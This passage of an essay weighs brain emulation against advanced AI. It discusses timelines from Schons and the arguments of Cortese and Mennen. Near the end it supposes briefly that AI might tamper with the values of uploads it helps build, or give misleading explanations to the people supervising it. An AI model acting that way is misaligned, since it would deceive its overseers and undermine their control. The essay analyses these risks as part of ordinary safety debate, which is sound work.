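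Engineers might try to save time by using machine learning to train the parts of the model they don't understand until the model works, but the writer thinks this would make matters worse. Such a model might behave like the original person for thirty seconds, then gradually become something else as its artificial learning rules took over. It would be capable without being reliably human, and it would show AI developers how to build similar systems. The project would be hard to keep secret because it would need so many people and take so long.

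The argument assumes that knowledge about brains is useful for building AI. Mennen questions whether this is true of wiring maps. Evolution fitted the brain's wiring to the particular behaviour of its neurons, so a map of that wiring may be of little use to somebody building a network from very different artificial neurons. Better models of neurons would be more dangerous because they could make the map useful, so Mennen suggests that it may be safer to work on scanning than on neuron models. The forum writer also accepts that mapping might be safe on balance.

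Mennen accepted that training a network on brain activity, as Gwern proposed, could avoid this difficulty. A network with the fly's wiring and artificial neurons successfully controlled a simulated body, which is another small piece of evidence against Mennen. This is still far from showing that a human connectome would help anyone build a better research agent.

Cortese made the opposite forecast in the Lifeboat Foundation essay. Because copying a brain doesn't require knowing how to build a mind, Cortese concluded that making an upload and having it build the AI could take less effort than building the AI directly. To Cortese, only some neurobiology seemed to be missing.

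### After AI has come first

AI developers also found a way to proceed without a theory of how minds work, because training can produce abilities that nobody designed. The neurobiology that Cortese was waiting for is still missing, while AI solves open problems in mathematics and does a growing share of the work of improving itself.

The critics were therefore right about the order, but mostly for a reason their argument didn't depend on. Today's leading models learned chiefly from text, code and practice at tasks, without anybody scanning a human brain in detail. This also weakens the case that emulation research is harmful. The forum writer accepts that such research would add little danger if another group had already worked out the brain's most useful algorithms. The same may be true if AI developers have found other algorithms that work as well. Brain data could still matter if it helped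 AI agents with tasks they still do badly.

The scenarios that began with an upload have lost most of their purpose. Cortese's lone upload was supposed to use its head start to build AI. Shulman's copied engineers would do jobs that laboratories increasingly give to AI agents, and Hanson's uploaded lawyers would have to compete with AI that doesn't require scanning a brain. Schons's optimistic guess for the first human upload is the late 2040s, about twenty years after OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher. Even if full automation took ten times as long as the naive extrapolation suggests, it would still arrive about a decade before the first upload.

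**AI could make uploads possible sooner.** It could take over proofreading brain maps, fit models to recordings and work out why emulated tissue behaves differently from the real tissue. It could also design better microscopes. But somebody would still have to build the microscopes, prepare the tissue and wait for living neurons to mature.

In the biomedical projects that Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed, experiments took 27% of the time. As a rough calculation, if the 22 years or so until Schons's date divided in the same way, and AI did all the mental work instantly, about six years would remain. Robots or a better scanning method could shorten that, while the need to build tens of thousands of microscopes could lengthen it. If somebody still wanted to fund the work, uploads might therefore follow within a decade of AI that could do nearly all the thinking.

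Companies would have little reason to pay for uploads, since the same computers could run AI agents. People who hoped to outlive their bodies might pay, and so might a government that wanted officials who could think as fast as the AI they supervised. But if AI had done most of the work of building those uploads, the government would have to trust that AI or find a way to check that each copy was faithful and that nobody had tampered with its values. Having to trust the AI would make the uploads much less useful for controlling AI.

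**Advanced AI would make it easier for uploads to enhance themselves, but less useful.** AI might supply the theory of the brain that earlier scenarios lacked. An upload could then work out which change to make and why, instead of testing thousands of altered copies, and might finish enhancing itself in weeks instead of centuries. But by then the research it was preparing for might already be finished, or AI might be doing it faster.

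Suppose that AI is ten times as productive as an unmodified upload and doubles its productivity every year. An upload that spends two years of outside time on enhancement must become 40 times as productive as it was to match the AI. Doubling its abilities, which would have been a great advantage over biological researchers, would leave it at a twentieth of the AI's productivity. The upload would also have to remain recognisably the same person, a limit that doesn't apply to the AI.

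The upload might still want to enhance itself for other reasons, such as to follow what the AI was doing, notice when an explanation was misleading, or understand mathematics that no unmodified person could. Those abilities could be valuable to other people if they trusted the upload more than the AI. An owner who only wanted more research would probably spend the money on more agents.
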